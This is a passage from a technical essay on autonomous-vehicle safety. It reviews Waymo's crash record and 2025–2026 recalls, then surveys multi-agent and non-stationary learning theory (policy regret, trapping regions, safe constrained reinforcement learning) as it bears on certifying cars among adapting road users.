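Millard-Ball's forecast assumes that the cars stay risk-averse, but Waymo has since changed how its cars drive. In 2025 Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" (passage reprinted by Human Progress). He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

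If people can no longer be sure that a Waymo will give way, they have less reason to cut in front of it. In the simulator study by Reddy and colleagues, drivers left more room for aggressive cars, which supports this. But a more assertive car may be more dangerous when someone does step out. At the invented crossing, assertive driving would have to cut step-outs from 30% to 10% to bring the risk back to the certified limit. If it also doubled the chance that a step-out ends in a collision, step-outs would have to fall to 5%.

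Complaints about the cars also changed. Austin residents quoted by InsideEVs thought that Waymos had become more aggressive and ran stop signs. These are again anecdotes, but the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has documented a related problem. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The report notes that Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up buses. It does not attribute the fault to the more assertive style, but the case shows how a feature meant to keep traffic moving can conflict with a rule that protects children.

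### The crash record

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published a comparison of Waymo with human drivers. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the regulator, whereas people report only about half of their crashes to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They found 159 that a reasonable person would or might have reported, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

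Those cars had driven about 50 million miles. The table compares their crashes with the number expected if they had crashed as often per mile as human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. A ratio below 1 means that Waymo's rate was lower:

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rate | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
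| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 74 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hit from behind, two vehicles | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Hit the vehicle ahead, two vehicles | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 1.1 | – |

Waymo's cars had a 68% lower crash rate than human drivers and an 81% lower rate of injury crashes, differences far too large to be due to chance. Judging the descriptions was subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted doubtful cases against the automated cars, and earlier studies using other methods found similar reductions. Nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which partly explains the low injury rate. The human drivers in the comparison also include drunk and distracted ones, so a car could crash less often than they do and still not be safe.

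The results show no sign that exploitation was causing more crashes. Waymo's mileage more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, while its crash rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Other drivers also seem to have rear-ended Waymo cars less often than they did human-driven ones.

The study is much less informative about pedestrians and cyclists, the people who matter most for Millard-Ball's forecast. It recorded only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes, so Waymo's true rates could be well below or well above those of human drivers. The absence of deaths is also weak evidence, because even at the human rate there would have been about a one in three chance of no deaths. The data end in December 2024, before Waymo described its cars as confidently assertive. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026),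 the institute's president, David Harkey, said the results showed that the cars were safer "on a limited scale", but that the current data system could not continuously monitor a large expansion.

### When people suspend the usual rules

Crash rates leave out incidents in which a car hits nothing but still creates a danger or gets in the way. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found hundreds of reported incidents, including cars that failed to yield to pedestrians or interfered with emergency crews. Officials in Austin said that Waymos had obstructed the response to a mass shooting. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars froze in large numbers. This looked like the frozen robot problem on the scale of a city, although the immediate trigger was dead traffic signals rather than a crowd. Waymo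 told CNN that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its rides.

The most serious regulatory action came in November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A day later, another Waymo met a traffic break near San Francisco. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that crews can clear debris or an accident ahead. The Waymo tried to pass the police cars, briefly using the shoulder, before the police blocked its way.

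California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. It was the second such halt in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had already issued a recall in June because its cars might enter freeway construction zones at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), this could happen because the cars failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

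On 20 November Waymo announced two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic by hand (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Waymo had already corrected the software that failed to keep cars stopped for police hand signals. It had no final remedy for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

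The officers in these incidents did what they do with human drivers and were not exploiting the cars. Such situations make up a tiny part of ordinary traffic, so a model can predict people well on average and still fail in these situations. Assuming that others follow rules doesn't help much either. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety relies on lanes and right of way, and an officer can suspend both.

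Even a valid proof that the car avoids collisions with nearby vehicles might not have prevented the danger. A Waymo could pass a patrol car without touching it and then reach workers who believed the police had stopped all traffic. The proof would need to account for why the officer blocked the road, which is harder to specify than a minimum distance.

Waymo's record is therefore evidence of a low average crash rate on ordinary streets up to 2024, but it does not guarantee how its cars will respond to people. The known failures cluster around emergencies, roadworks and people directing traffic. Nobody can calculate the failure rate in these situations without knowing how often the cars met them and handled them correctly.

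### Measuring exploitation as the fleet grows

Researchers would detect a change much sooner by counting step-outs than by counting crashes, as at the invented crossing. If Waymo's cars hit one pedestrian every 50 million miles, researchers would need more than a billion miles of driving both before and after a change to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They would need only about 3,800 approaches in each period to have the same chance of detecting a rise in step-outs from 2% to 3%.

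Waymo's cars already record the movements of the people and vehicles around them. The company could use these recordings to publish how often pedestrians step out when the car has priority, how much room drivers leave when they cut in, and how hard the car brakes. Researchers would need the figures by month and neighbourhood, along with the number of robotaxis there and the software version. Otherwise they could mistake a change in the cars' driving for a change in people's behaviour.

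Researchers would also need to compare how people behave around human-driven cars on the same streets, because people might be taking more risks around all cars. Comparing cities that receive robotaxis at different times could help separate what people learn about robotaxis from a general change in risk-taking.

A more direct test would be to repeat the Dutch experiment in Phoenix, where Waymo has offered public rides since 2020, and in a similar city without robotaxis. The same person would drive the same car in both cities, with the car sometimes disguised as a Waymo. If the disguise led people to accept shorter gaps, and this effect was larger in Phoenix, experience with robotaxis would be a likely explanation. Waymo's software updates could not explain the difference, because a human would be driving.

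American companies do not have to publish even their mileage, although Waymo does so voluntarily. In Arizona, a bill that would have made companies report near-misses failed to advance, according to Maxwell. Teoh and colleagues want companies to be required to report their mileage by month and location. This would show how much people in each city are exposed to the cars, but not whether people are learning to step out in front of them.

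## What can be guaranteed when the other agents are learning too

In the robotaxi studies, people learn about cars whose software changes only when the company updates it. If the cars also learned from every encounter, or shared the road with another company's learning cars, people and cars would all be adapting to one another at once. Engineers could still measure μ, but the measurement would start going out of date immediately.

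One formula covers many kinds of simultaneous learning:

x_{t+1} = x_t + γF(x_t)

Here x lists every learner's current strategy, for example how often each car insists on going first. F gives the direction in which each learner changes its own part of the list, and γ is the step size. Each learner's gain from changing depends on what the others do, so F depends on all of x. Certification would be much easier if x always settled at a point where F is zero, because engineers could then concentrate on that point.

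### Learning that never settles

Suppose two learners each choose a number, x and y. The first earns xy and the second earns −xy, and each moves in the direction that raises its own reward fastest. The learning direction is F = (y, −x), which is zero only at (0, 0). But with step size γ, every step multiplies their distance from that point by √(1 + γ²), so they spiral away from it. With γ = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps.

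Learning can be much less regular than this, even in rock-paper-scissors. *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two Person Game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) studied a version in which each player adjusts how often they make each move to improve their average score. When one player's gain was the other's loss, the learning was chaotic, and its path could be simple or complex depending on where the players started. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the starting point grows until long-range forecasts are useless. When the players' interests were not exactly opposed, they went through temporary periods of chaos. A follow-up, *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, found that players who gradually forget the past can also fall into repeating cycles or lasting chaos.

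Learning seems less likely to settle at a stable point when there are more players. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, analysed games with random payoffs and many possible actions. They found that the range of conditions under which learning settled shrank to nothing as the number of players grew. This may not apply to traffic, where payoffs aren't random. People can also fail to settle. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, found persistent cycles in how groups of people played the game in a laboratory.

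These results undermine any certificate that assumes simple learners will converge. They do not show that the learners become dangerous, since a strategy can keep changing forever while staying within a harmless range.

### Why a better learning rule is not enough

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, asked whether any learning rule could always reach a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. They considered "uncoupled" rules, in which a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoffs. Rival car companies are roughly in this position, because each can watch how the other's cars drive but doesn't know what rewards the other's engineers chose.

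"Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium" (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) studies smooth, deterministic rules by which players adjust their current strategies without using each other's payoffs. It proves that no such rule reaches equilibrium in every game, even when only games with a single equilibrium are considered. One of its proofs uses three players with two options each. The first wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses each option half the time.

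Suppose the first player drifts to 51% while the others stay at 50%. A slight change in the third player's payoffs would make this combination the new equilibrium, and a successful rule would then have to leave the first player at 51%. But the first player doesn't know the third player's payoffs, so an uncoupled rule must also leave the first player at 51% in the original game. The same argument applies to each player, so nobody corrects their own deviation. The rates at which small deviations grow or shrink therefore add up to zero, so the deviations cannot all shrink.

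The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules that run in continuous time and use only the current strategies. A rule counts as successful only if small deviations die out exponentially. Hart and Mas-Colell list uncoupled rules that reach equilibrium in special families of games, including two-player games of pure conflict, but the spiralling rule above is not one of these rules. Other uncoupled rules lead to correlated equilibria, in which players may coordinate their choices, as drivers do by obeying a traffic light. Hart and Mas-Colell joke about a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which some coordination must come from either the equilibrium or the learning.

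Learning rules can also avoid the theorem's limit by using randomness and a little memory. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) gives a rule that uses only the last two rounds of play. If no player changed action between those rounds, and a player's own action was a best reply to the others, that player repeats it. Otherwise the player picks an action at random. If the game has an equilibrium without randomised actions, the players eventually reach one and stay there.

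This would be a slow and dangerous way to teach cars to share a junction. Five cars with four possible actions each have 1,024 combinations. If only one is an equilibrium, the cars have to hit it by chance twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds on average. Until then they try combinations almost at random, including those that cause crashes.

Even if the cars reached an equilibrium, they could still be unsafe, just as stable behaviour at the invented crossing can leave the risk above the limit. An engineer therefore needs to know which strategies the learners might pass through and whether all of them are safe.

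### Rational agents who cannot predict each other

Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that in some games, perfectly rational players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. So a car without an equilibrium to rely on can't always learn to predict the other learners instead.

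For example, suppose a parking inspector learns that a driver parks illegally in Mill Street on 80% of days, and starts checking Mill Street every day. The driver notices and moves to another street. The prediction fails because the inspector acted on it. In Foster and Young's games, this feedback recurs, and the predicted probability of some action is substantially wrong for a positive fraction of the time.

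The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a car will predict other learners well once it has collected enough data about their actions. It does not show that pedestrians are unpredictable, because it is about particular games and perfectly rational players. Habit probably makes most pedestrians easier to predict than those players.

### Policy regret

Researchers often measure a learner by its regret, the reward it lost compared with the best fixed policy. The usual version, external regret, assumes the other agents would have behaved the same way whatever the learner did.

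Suppose a car meets the same driver 100 times at a narrow bridge, and each either yields or pushes forward. The car gets 3 points if both yield, 5 if it alone pushes, 1 if both push, and 0 if it alone yields. The driver yields the first time and then copies the car's previous move. A car that always pushes gets 5 + 99 = 104 points. Pushing was the best reply to what the driver did each time, so the car's external regret is zero. But if the car had always yielded, the driver would have yielded too, and the car would have got 300 points.

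Policy regret counts this loss of 196. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, define it for Markov games as

PR(T) = max_π Σ_t [V(π, f_t(π, …, π)) − V(π_t, f_t(π_1, …, π_t))]

The sum runs over T episodes, π_t is the learner's policy in episode t, and V is the expected reward in an episode. The function f_t gives the opponent's policy in response to all the learner's policies so far. The first term is therefore the expected reward if the learner had used π from the beginning and the opponent had responded to that history.

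Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that for any learner, there is a game and an opponent for which policy regret grows in proportion to T. Their proof uses an opponent who always remembers the first episode. In a simple version, the learner begins by choosing A or B, and the opponent has secretly picked one as correct. If the learner chooses correctly, it earns 1 in every episode; otherwise it earns nothing, whatever it does later. A learner that tosses a coin loses T/2 on average, and no other learner can guarantee a smaller loss, because it must choose before it has any information. A neighbourhood that decided in the first week whether to accept delivery robots, and never changed its mind, would be an opponent of this kind.

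### Which opponents a learner can learn

The table shows how policy regret depends on the opponent. S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions available to the learner and the opponent, and H is the number of steps in an episode. The results of Nguyen-Tang and Arora leave out constant factors, and the upper limits also leave out logarithms:

| Opponent | Policy regret after T episodes |
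|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | At least T |
| Remembers m episodes, response rule may change | At least √(T(SA)^H) |
| Remembers m episodes, fixed response rule | At least the smaller of T and A^(HS) |
| Responds only to the current policy, fixed and consistent | At most H³S²AB + √(H⁵SA²BT) |
| Remembers m episodes, fixed and consistent | At most proportional to √(T/d*) once T is large |

The second row applies even to an opponent that ignores the learner, as long as its behaviour can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. In the third row, the opponent follows a fixed rule but may respond completely differently to two almost identical policies, so the learner may have to try every policy. With 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, there are 3^50 policies, or about 7 × 10²³.

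This is manageable if the opponent is "consistent", meaning that when two of the learner's policies do the same thing in a given state and step, the opponent responds to both in the same way there. The learner in this example then has to estimate only 5 × 10 × 3 = 150 responses, and average regret per episode shrinks as 1/√T. But if the opponent also has three actions and rewards are at most 1 per step, the limit in the fourth row stays above the largest possible regret until about 72,000 episodes, even without the missing factors.

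Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for opponents who pursue their own interests, since responding arbitrarily would not help them. But people can break this condition by generalising from one place to another. Someone who has seen a car stop at a busy junction may step out in front of it at a quiet crossing, even though the car's policy there has not changed. If the opponent is only approximately consistent, the limit on regret gains a term proportional to T, so the average regret may never fall to zero.

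The last row also requires the learner to know an upper bound on how long the opponent remembers, and to keep each policy long enough for the opponent to forget the previous one. The quantity d* is the chance of reaching the least likely situation that can occur. If that chance is one in a million, the limit in that row is a thousand times higher than if d* were 1. The algorithms also search an exponentially large set of policies, which Nguyen-Tang and Arora leave as an open computational problem.

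Even external regret can be hard to keep low when the other agent's policy is hidden. Liu, Wang and Jin (*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, 2022) studied a learner that sees only its opponent's actions. They proved that regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes for about the first 2^H episodes, where H is the number of steps in each episode, even if the opponent never changes its policy. The opponent's choices may depend on everything that has happened in the episode, so it can act like a combination lock that rewards only one sequence of moves. If the learner has two options at each of 30 steps, there are about a billion possible sequences.

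Liu and colleagues show that a learner can keep external regret to the order of √K over K episodes if the opponent reveals its policy after each episode and the learner is compared only with policies that look at nothing but the current state. They also prove that low regret can be computationally hard to achieve even in this easier setting. Nguyen-Tang and Arora point out that revealed policies do not solve the problem of policy regret either, because the learner still has to know how the opponent would have responded to a different history. Car companies could perhaps disclose their software to each other, but pedestrians have no equivalent way to reveal their policies.

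All these lower limits come from opponents designed to be difficult, and ordinary road users may be much easier to learn. But engineers can use the better results only if they show that the people and machines around the car forget, follow a fixed rule and respond consistently.

### Boxes that learning cannot leave

Engineers may not need to know where learning ends up if they can prove that it never produces unacceptable behaviour. Czechowski and Oliehoek (2023), in *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, suggest looking for a bounded set of joint strategies from which every learning step leads to a point strictly inside the set. Learners that start in the set never leave it, even if their strategies cycle for ever or change chaotically.

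For a box, it is enough to check the faces, provided that the learning steps are small. On the face where a strategy has its lowest allowed value, F must increase that strategy, and on the opposite face F must decrease it. Take the two learners from the earlier example and add a penalty for extreme choices, so the first earns xy − x² and the second earns −xy − y². The learning direction becomes

F = (−2x + y, −x − 2y)

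On the right face of the box [−1, 1]², x is 1 and its rate of change is −2 + y, which lies between −3 and −1. On the left face, the rate is 2 + y, which lies between 1 and 3. The rates of change of y on the top and bottom faces have the same ranges, respectively, so F points inwards everywhere on the boundary.

Without the penalty, F is (y, −x) again. On the right face, x now changes at rate y, which is positive on the upper half, so the learners can leave there. At (1, 0.5), for example, the next step takes x to 1 + 0.5γ.

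Small steps matter because learners could otherwise jump across the box and out of the other side. With the penalty and γ = 0.7, they would go from (1, −1) to (−1.1, −0.3). Czechowski and Oliehoek prove that a box with inward-pointing faces is a trapping region if

γ < m/(LM)

Here m is the slowest inward rate on any face, M is the fastest rate of change of any strategy anywhere in the box, and L limits how quickly F changes between points. In the example m = 1, M = 3 and L = √5, so the condition requires γ to be below about 0.15. This is stricter than necessary, since a direct calculation shows that any γ below 2/3 works.

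Czechowski and Oliehoek also give an example in which learning never settles but stays inside a box. One learner tries to minimise x⁴ + εxy and the other y⁴ − εxy, where ε sets how strongly they affect each other. The point (0, 0) repels them, but if a box extends more than √ε/2 from zero in each direction, the learning updates point inward on all its faces. For a box extending 0.1 from zero, they report success at ε = 0.04 with a step-size limit of 10⁻¹⁷. But at that value the inward rate at a corner is exactly zero, so the box fails the test, and the tiny limit probably comes from rounding error.

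### Four learning traffic lights

Czechowski and Oliehoek ran their practical test in a traffic simulator with four junctions, each 200 m from its two nearest neighbours. Each junction had a 60-second cycle and learned how to divide the green time between two directions so that fewer vehicles waited on its own approaches. The researchers wanted every direction to keep at least 20 seconds of green, however the junctions learned. Since the two directions share the 60 seconds, each one's green time had to stay between 20 and 40 seconds at all four junctions.

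This gives a four-dimensional box with eight faces. They tested a grid of 125 points on each face, and learning moved inwards at all 1,000 points. The check took about half an hour on 32 processors, while simulating one learning path of 500 steps took about eight hours on one. The four paths they plotted started on the boundary and stayed in the box.

This is good evidence but not a proof, because the grid points were five seconds apart and learning might point outwards somewhere between them. Czechowski and Oliehoek give a condition that would rule this out, but it requires a limit on how sharply F changes, which they did not have for the simulator. The simulated traffic also followed a fixed pattern with no turns. If real drivers learned to avoid a slow junction, F would change, and the engineers would have to check the box again.

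The number of points also grows exponentially. With ten junctions and the same spacing, the grid would have about 39 million points, and the check would take more than two years on the same processors. Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest using symmetries between agents to reduce the work.

Every learner also has to follow the learning rule that the engineers checked. A road authority could require this of automated vehicles before approving them, as Czechowski and Oliehoek propose, but it could not require it of pedestrians. Because the box contains strategies rather than vehicles, the engineers would still have to prove that every combination of driving policies in it avoids collisions.

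### When one algorithm trains everyone

If engineers choose the algorithm that all the agents run, they can build a safety constraint into it. Kushwaha and colleagues describe safe learning for several agents as a young field with many open problems. Much of the work limits expected total cost, as in the single-agent case, instead of forbidding unsafe states at every step.

*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) studies two players who compete for reward but share a safety budget b. Each player moves through their own states, and neither knows the transition probabilities at first. The algorithm sets a penalty that rises when the two players together use more than b and falls when they use less, so both have to give up some reward when it is high. Over T episodes, regret and total violation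 both grow no faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the game.

One algorithm produces both players' policies, so the guarantee doesn't cover a rival who learns in some other way. The rewards may change arbitrarily, but the safety costs must vary randomly around fixed averages. This restriction is needed because no algorithm can keep both regret and constraint violation low if an adversary changes the constraints.

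Total violation can also be low even when one episode is disastrous. Ding and colleagues let underspending in some episodes offset overspending in others, so players with a budget of 1 per episode could use none of it for nine episodes and 10 in the tenth, and their total violation would be zero. Even without such offsetting, √T is a weak limit for serious harm. If each unit of violation is a collision and the other factors are left out, the guarantee would allow 1,000 collisions beyond the budget over a million episodes. This excess of 0.1% is ten times the whole limit at the invented crossing. It would fall to that limit only after 100 million episodes, by which time the guarantee would have allowed 10,000 extra collisions.

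*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) uses a stricter constraint that must hold in every state the agents visit. The agents cooperate and share one reward. Each has a task policy for earning this reward and a safety policy whose only objective is to keep the group out of failure. The safety policies determine the group's safe set. While the group is in this set, an agent may take an action only if the safety policies could still keep everyone safe afterwards, given what the others are doing. If the group is outside the set, the agents concentrate on limiting the violation.

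The agents improve their policies one at a time, each accounting for the changes already made. With ten agents and five actions each, they compare 50 options in each state instead of almost 10 million combinations. Li and Azizan prove that the process converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve the group's result by changing its own policy without breaking the shared constraint.

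Changing one policy at a time can miss solutions that need two changes at once. Suppose two cars meet on a lane so narrow that they can pass only if both pull over. If both policies are to drive straight on, neither car can prevent the collision by pulling over alone, so the algorithm may stop at those policies and leave this situation out of its safe set. Leaving it out is cautious, but it may restrict the cars more than safety requires. Li and Azizan accept this limitation in exchange for faster computation.

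The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agents' actions completely determine what happens next. For larger problems, Li and Azizan approximate the method with neural networks. In their benchmarks, this version earned much higher rewards than existing methods and violated the constraints less often, but the proof of convergence does not cover it. The guarantee also requires every agent to take part in the scheme. One company could use it for its own warehouse robots, but the guarantee would not extend to a worker who walked between them.

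### Safe sets that do not depend on learning

A guarantee based on a worst-case safe set doesn't need most of these conditions. The set accounts for every move the other agents can make within the control bound, so the guarantee holds whether they are learning, cycling or behaving chaotically. The ego agent can learn too, as long as a safety filter keeps it inside the set. If behavior never settles, the ego agent may take longer or earn less reward, but the proof still holds.

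The drawbacks are the caution, heavy computation and risk of freezing described earlier. Learning can make the caution a bigger problem, because people who discover when the filter brakes can stop the car whenever they like, much as Millard-Ball predicted. The car remains safe but may not reach its destination.

The company could let the car learn how to discourage this without leaving the safe set, perhaps by choosing quieter routes or slowing down earlier. It would then want low policy regret, which accounts for how people would come to behave under each alternative. The lower limits also apply here. If people never forget how the first cars behaved, the company may be unable to recover from a bad start through learning, even though the cars never hit anyone.

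## Environments that drift and how fast an agent must adapt

A car's worst-case safe set holds however the other agents learn, but it can still fail if the brakes wear out or the city redraws a junction. This drift happens regardless of what the car does. Engineers can give guarantees in a drifting environment if they can bound how much it changes, but the guarantees weaken as the bound increases.

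### A budget for change

The usual limit is a variation budget. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025), which is about choosing which of several changing processes to act on, measures the total variation of a transition model over T episodes as

V = Σ_t max_{s,a} Σ_{s'} |P_t(s'|s,a) − P_{t−1}(s'|s,a)|

Drift can be measured by finding the largest change in outcome probabilities for any state and action from each episode to the next, then adding up these changes. Suppose a car's brakes stop it in time in 99.9% of emergencies, and wear lowers this by 0.01 percentage points a day for 500 days. Each day changes two probabilities, success and failure, by 0.0001, so the total is 0.1. A sudden fault that lowered the success rate by the same five percentage points would give the same total. But if the rate falls by five points every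 autumn and recovers every spring, the total grows by 0.2 every year and eventually exceeds any fixed budget for drift.

Some researchers instead count abrupt changes, such as a new road layout. Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, point out that if an environment switches S times and is otherwise constant, its variation is at most proportional to S times the number of steps in an episode.

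The guarantee usually concerns dynamic regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy for each episode's environment. In the 2025 paper on changing processes, this regret grows roughly as T^(2/3)V^(1/3). If V grows in proportion to T, say V = vT, the regret grows as v^(1/3)T, so the average loss per episode never falls to zero. With v = 0.001, it stays at about 0.1, ignoring other factors.

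The cube root comes from a trade-off between using more data and using only recent data. Suppose engineers estimate a brake's success rate from its last w trials. The standard error is at most 0.5/√w, and if the true rate moves by up to v per trial, the older trials add a bias of up to about vw/2. With v = 0.0001, the sum of these two bounds is smallest at about 290 trials, where it is 4.4 percentage points. With 5,000 trials, the standard error would be at most 0.7 points, but the bias could be 25. Collecting data for longer doesn't reduce the minimum, because old trials go out of date as new ones arrive. The minimum is proportional to the cube root of v, so halving it would require the drift to be eight times slower.

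Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, prove a similar result for learned models of physical systems. With high probability, the model's error is at most

βσ + ξ Σ ‖f_{s+1} − f_s‖

Here σ is the model's estimate of its uncertainty, β sets the width of the confidence interval, and the sum measures how much the true dynamics f drifted over the episodes whose data the model still uses. The factor ξ grows with the number of those episodes. A model trained on all past data can therefore have a small σ and still be badly wrong. In a simulated pendulum whose motor suddenly weakened, two versions that discarded old data recovered, while one that kept all its data did not. The proof limits how much reward is lost but does not limit failures.

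### Constraints that change within a budget

Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, allow the rewards, safety constraint and transition model to drift within a total budget B. Their algorithm uses a slightly stricter constraint than the real one and periodically restarts, discarding what it has learned. Over K episodes, it restarts every K^0.6/B^(2/3) episodes, so with a million episodes and a budget of 8, it restarts about every 1,000 episodes.

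They prove that regret grows no faster than B^(1/3)K^(4/5), leaving out other factors, and that the total expected violation is zero. But the proof applies only to very long runs, with more than 10^51 episodes needed for a problem with 10 states, 3 actions, 5 steps and a policy that always satisfies the constraint with a margin of 1. The algorithm may work much sooner, but no car will complete enough episodes for the guarantee to apply. The violation is also summed over all episodes, so later caution can cancel earlier violations.

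The algorithm has to know B to choose when to restart. Wei and colleagues also give a version that works without knowing B, but its regret grows as K^(8/9). Ding and Lavaei require either a known budget for each period between restarts or a known safety margin that some policy achieves in every episode. They consider it difficult or impossible to keep violations small without knowing how the environment will change.

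### Why regret and violation cannot both stay low

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that if the constraint may change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee that both regret and total violation grow more slowly than time. Regret here is the reward lost compared with the best fixed policy that would have met the constraint on average.

Their example has two actions and two conditions, which can be read as a car choosing its speed on dry and icy days. The average cost must not exceed zero, and a negative cost offsets a positive one:

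| | Dry day | Icy day |
|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | Reward 1, cost −1 | Reward 1, cost 1 |
| Drive slowly | Reward 0, cost −1 | Reward −1, cost −1 |

Suppose the first 100 days are icy, and the car doesn't know whether the ice will last or when someone will check its record. If it drives fast every day, its total cost on day 100 is 100. If it drives fast on half the days, its total cost and reward are both zero. If the next 100 days are dry, driving fast on all 200 days would have met the constraint, because the costs cancel, and would have given a total reward of 200. The car that drove fast on only half the icy days can get a total reward of at most 100.

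No compromise avoids the problem. If the car drives fast on a fraction a of the icy days, its violation on day 100 is 100(2a − 1) and its regret on day 200 is at least 200(1 − a), so the two add up to at least 100. With 1,000 icy days followed by 1,000 dry ones, they add up to at least 1,000.

The weather in this version does not depend on what the car does, so drift alone is enough to cause the conflict. Mannor and colleagues' proof uses an opponent that reacts to the car. The opponent keeps the road icy until the car has driven fast on at most three-quarters of all days, then keeps it dry for as many days as it was icy in that cycle. The car either keeps violating the constraint or repeatedly falls behind the best fixed policy by at least an eighth of a point per day.

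They also worked out the highest average reward a car can guarantee while meeting the constraint in the long run. In this example it is 1 − q, where q is the fraction of icy days. If half the days are icy, that is 0.5 a day, the same as the cautious car's 100 points in 200 days.

### A guaranteed fraction of the best reward

One way round the impossibility is to accept only part of the best reward. Suppose some safe policy beats the constraint by at least ρ in every round, while no policy ever exceeds it by more than 1. If the car follows the best policy with probability λ and the safe one otherwise, its expected violation in any round is at most

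λ − (1 − λ)ρ

This is zero or less if λ is at most ρ/(1 + ρ). If rewards are never negative, the mixture earns at least that fraction of the best policy's reward. In the ice example, driving slowly has a margin of 1, so the car may drive fast half the time whatever the weather. With a margin of 0.1, the fraction is 1/11, or about 9%.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee of this kind for a learner that sees only the results of its own actions. Total violation grows as √T, and the learner gets a fraction ρ/(H + ρ) of the best reward, where H is the number of steps in an episode. H replaces 1 because a policy can exceed the constraint at every step. The algorithm also achieves √T regret against a weaker baseline, the best policy that meets the constraint in every episode.

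*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) presents a learner that keeps constraint violation to √T even if no policy has a safety margin. If some policy has a margin ρ at every step, the learner also gets ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward available without any constraint.

Both papers prove their results, but they assume that the transition model stays fixed and only rewards and costs change. This assumption holds at a junction where the speed limit changes, but not on a road where the car begins to skid. When constraints change arbitrarily, both papers also allow safe episodes to offset unsafe ones.

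In *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) instead aim for the full reward and let the guarantee weaken as the constraints change more. They study bandit problems, which have actions but no states. Their measure C is the total distance between each round's average constraint values and the single fixed set of values that fits all rounds best. If the learner observes the constraint values of every action, regret and violation over T rounds both grow as √T + C, and safe rounds cannot cancel unsafe ones. If it observes only the constraint values of the action it took, the regret limit rises to √T + C√T. Over a million rounds with C = 500, √T + C is 1,500 and √T + C√T is 501,000.

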